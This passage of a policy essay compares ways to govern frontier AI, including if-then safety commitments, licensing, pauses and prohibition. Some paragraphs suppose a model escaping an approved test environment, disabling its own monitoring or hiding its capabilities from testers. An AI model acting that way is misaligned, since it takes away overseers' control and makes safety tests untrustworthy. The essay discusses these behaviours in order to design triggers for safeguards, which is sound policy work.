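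Narayanan and Kapoor count it as an advantage that resilience puts no costs on AI companies. That makes it easier to pass, but taxpayers and hospitals then pay to defend themselves against risks that companies create for profit. A levy on frontier developers could cover part of the cost. Funding is not enough, however, because resilience also depends on many agencies working together, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American federal government is not known for doing that well. They blame this weakness for the appeal of emergency measures, which a president can order alone.

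### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a commitment to put a safeguard in place if an AI model shows a stated capability or danger sign. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), and companies had already adopted early versions. Each commitment has a trigger, a test for it and a safeguard. The trigger might be that a model can guide someone with basic training in biology through making a dangerous virus. The test could compare how far volunteers get on harmless tasks of similar difficulty with and without the model's help. The safeguard might be strong protection against theft of the model, plus filters that block dangerous answers. If a model meets the trigger before the safeguard is ready, the company has to wait until it is.

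A company needs to set the alarm threshold somewhat below the dangerous level, because a model can improve between tests and the test may miss some of its abilities. But if the threshold is too low, repeated false alarms would delay harmless products and create pressure to relax the standard.

Sceptics can accept such a rule more easily than a permanent one, because most of the cost arises only if the capability appears. Suppose a permanent safeguard has a break-even probability of 1%. Imposing it only after a test that detects 80% of real dangers and gives a false alarm in 10% of harmless cases would lower that probability to about 0.13%, because the safeguard would rarely be imposed if AI is harmless. The AI experts' median of 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% both exceed that. If the test detects only 20% of real dangers, the break-even probability is 0.5%, which is above the superforecasters'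 median. The example leaves out the cost of testing and assumes that a safeguard introduced after the alarm works as well as a permanent one.

In May 2025, Anthropic acted on a commitment of this kind. It released its new model, Claude Opus 4, with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes similar triggers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but notes that Anthropic had also proposed letting itself weaken its safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without them.

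Competition then weakened the most important promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to the news site Semafor. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change makes some sense given the prisoner's dilemma between companies, but a commitment that lapses when competition is close will probably lapse when people need it most. SB 53 allows such revisions as long as the company publishes the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

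Mengesha and colleagues add that companies' thresholds differ and that outsiders cannot reliably check whether a model has crossed one. Even well-meaning companies may hold back from a joint effort if nobody knows where the danger begins. In experiments based on climate change, players contribute to a common fund to avoid a disaster. Mengesha reports that cooperation collapses when players are unsure how much is needed, even if they understand the stakes. He proposes a public registry in which companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their plans for the same set of emergencies. Officials could then spot gaps and make companies forfeit a bond if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

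A law could apply one trigger to every frontier company and have independent testers decide when a model meets it. The FRONTIER Act's conditional pause depends on a judgment that there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", which officials would argue over in the middle of an emergency. A better trigger would be an observable event, such as a model breaking out of an approved test environment or disabling its own monitoring. Because a model may hide what it can do, testing should take place during training as well as before release, though this would not remove the problem.

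### What the heavier rules require people to believe

| Measure | Main cost | Can governments undo it? | What supporters must believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | Staff time, some risk of leaked secrets | Easily | AI can cause serious accidents of some kind |
| Outside audits | Fees and possible delays | Fairly easily | Auditors will find faults that companies miss or hide |
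| Government expertise and testing | Public money | Easily, though lost expertise is slow to rebuild | Governments may need to act quickly one day |
| Resilience | Public money, extra work for hospitals and laboratories | Mostly | Hackers and pathogens are dangerous with or without better AI |
| If-then commitments set in law | Testing now, safeguards only after a trigger | Yes, but companies may lobby to weaken the trigger | Tests can detect a danger before it does harm |
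| Licensing | Delay, weaker competition, more power for officials | With difficulty, once licence holders defend it | Officials can tell which models are too dangerous |
| Temporary pause | Later cures and growth | Yes, but nobody can recover the lost time | The danger is near, rivals will stop too, and researchers will use the time well |
| Prohibition | The same costs for as long as it lasts | By repeal, though secret projects may have moved ahead | The danger is large and no safe method is likely soon |

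Licensing requires people to trust officials' judgment as well as the experts' warnings. Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it comes before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They point to the American government's attempt to restrict encryption, which officials feared criminals would use. The attempt included export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

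This comparison is a good argument against licensing every capable model to prevent misuse, since most users would lose something because of a few criminals. It is a weaker argument against licensing to prevent loss of control, because a company whose system escapes is directly responsible for the harm, and a licensing law that Congress debated and passed would not bypass normal government. Narayanan would probably still object. He told O'Reilly, a technology publisher, that AI safety does not require extraordinary steps such as pausing AI or banning open models. He believes this partly because he doesn't expect self-improving AI to escape the limits that have slowed other technologies. Someone who disagrees with him about that could accept most of his points about encryption and still want a licence for the largest training runs.

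The case for a pause also depends on beliefs about rival countries, and one model suggests that uncertainty could make an agreement between them easier. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a contest between a leading state and one that is behind. They race if both are confident that superhuman AI is possible and worry too little about catastrophe. With moderate uncertainty, both prefer to pause under a wider range of conditions, because neither is sure it could win. A smaller advantage for the winner has the same effect. The model is simplified, but it gives a reason to seek an agreement before either side thinks it is close to success. Public claims that superhuman AI "is arriving" could make such an agreement harder to reach.

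Prohibition requires people to agree on more than the other policies do. Its supporters have to persuade people that the danger will last, that other countries will comply, and that the benefits of superhuman AI are worth giving up until scientists agree on its safety, as the Statement on Superintelligence demands. Winter and Bullock think an international ban has no realistic chance in the near future, and argue that people who want one should support preparation in the meantime. A government could not enforce a limit on training without knowing who has the chips, what companies are training and how to inspect it. Some supporters of a ban may still fear that lighter laws will make the public complacent. Sceptics can accept much of the preparation for other reasons, such as preventing theft and investigating accidents.
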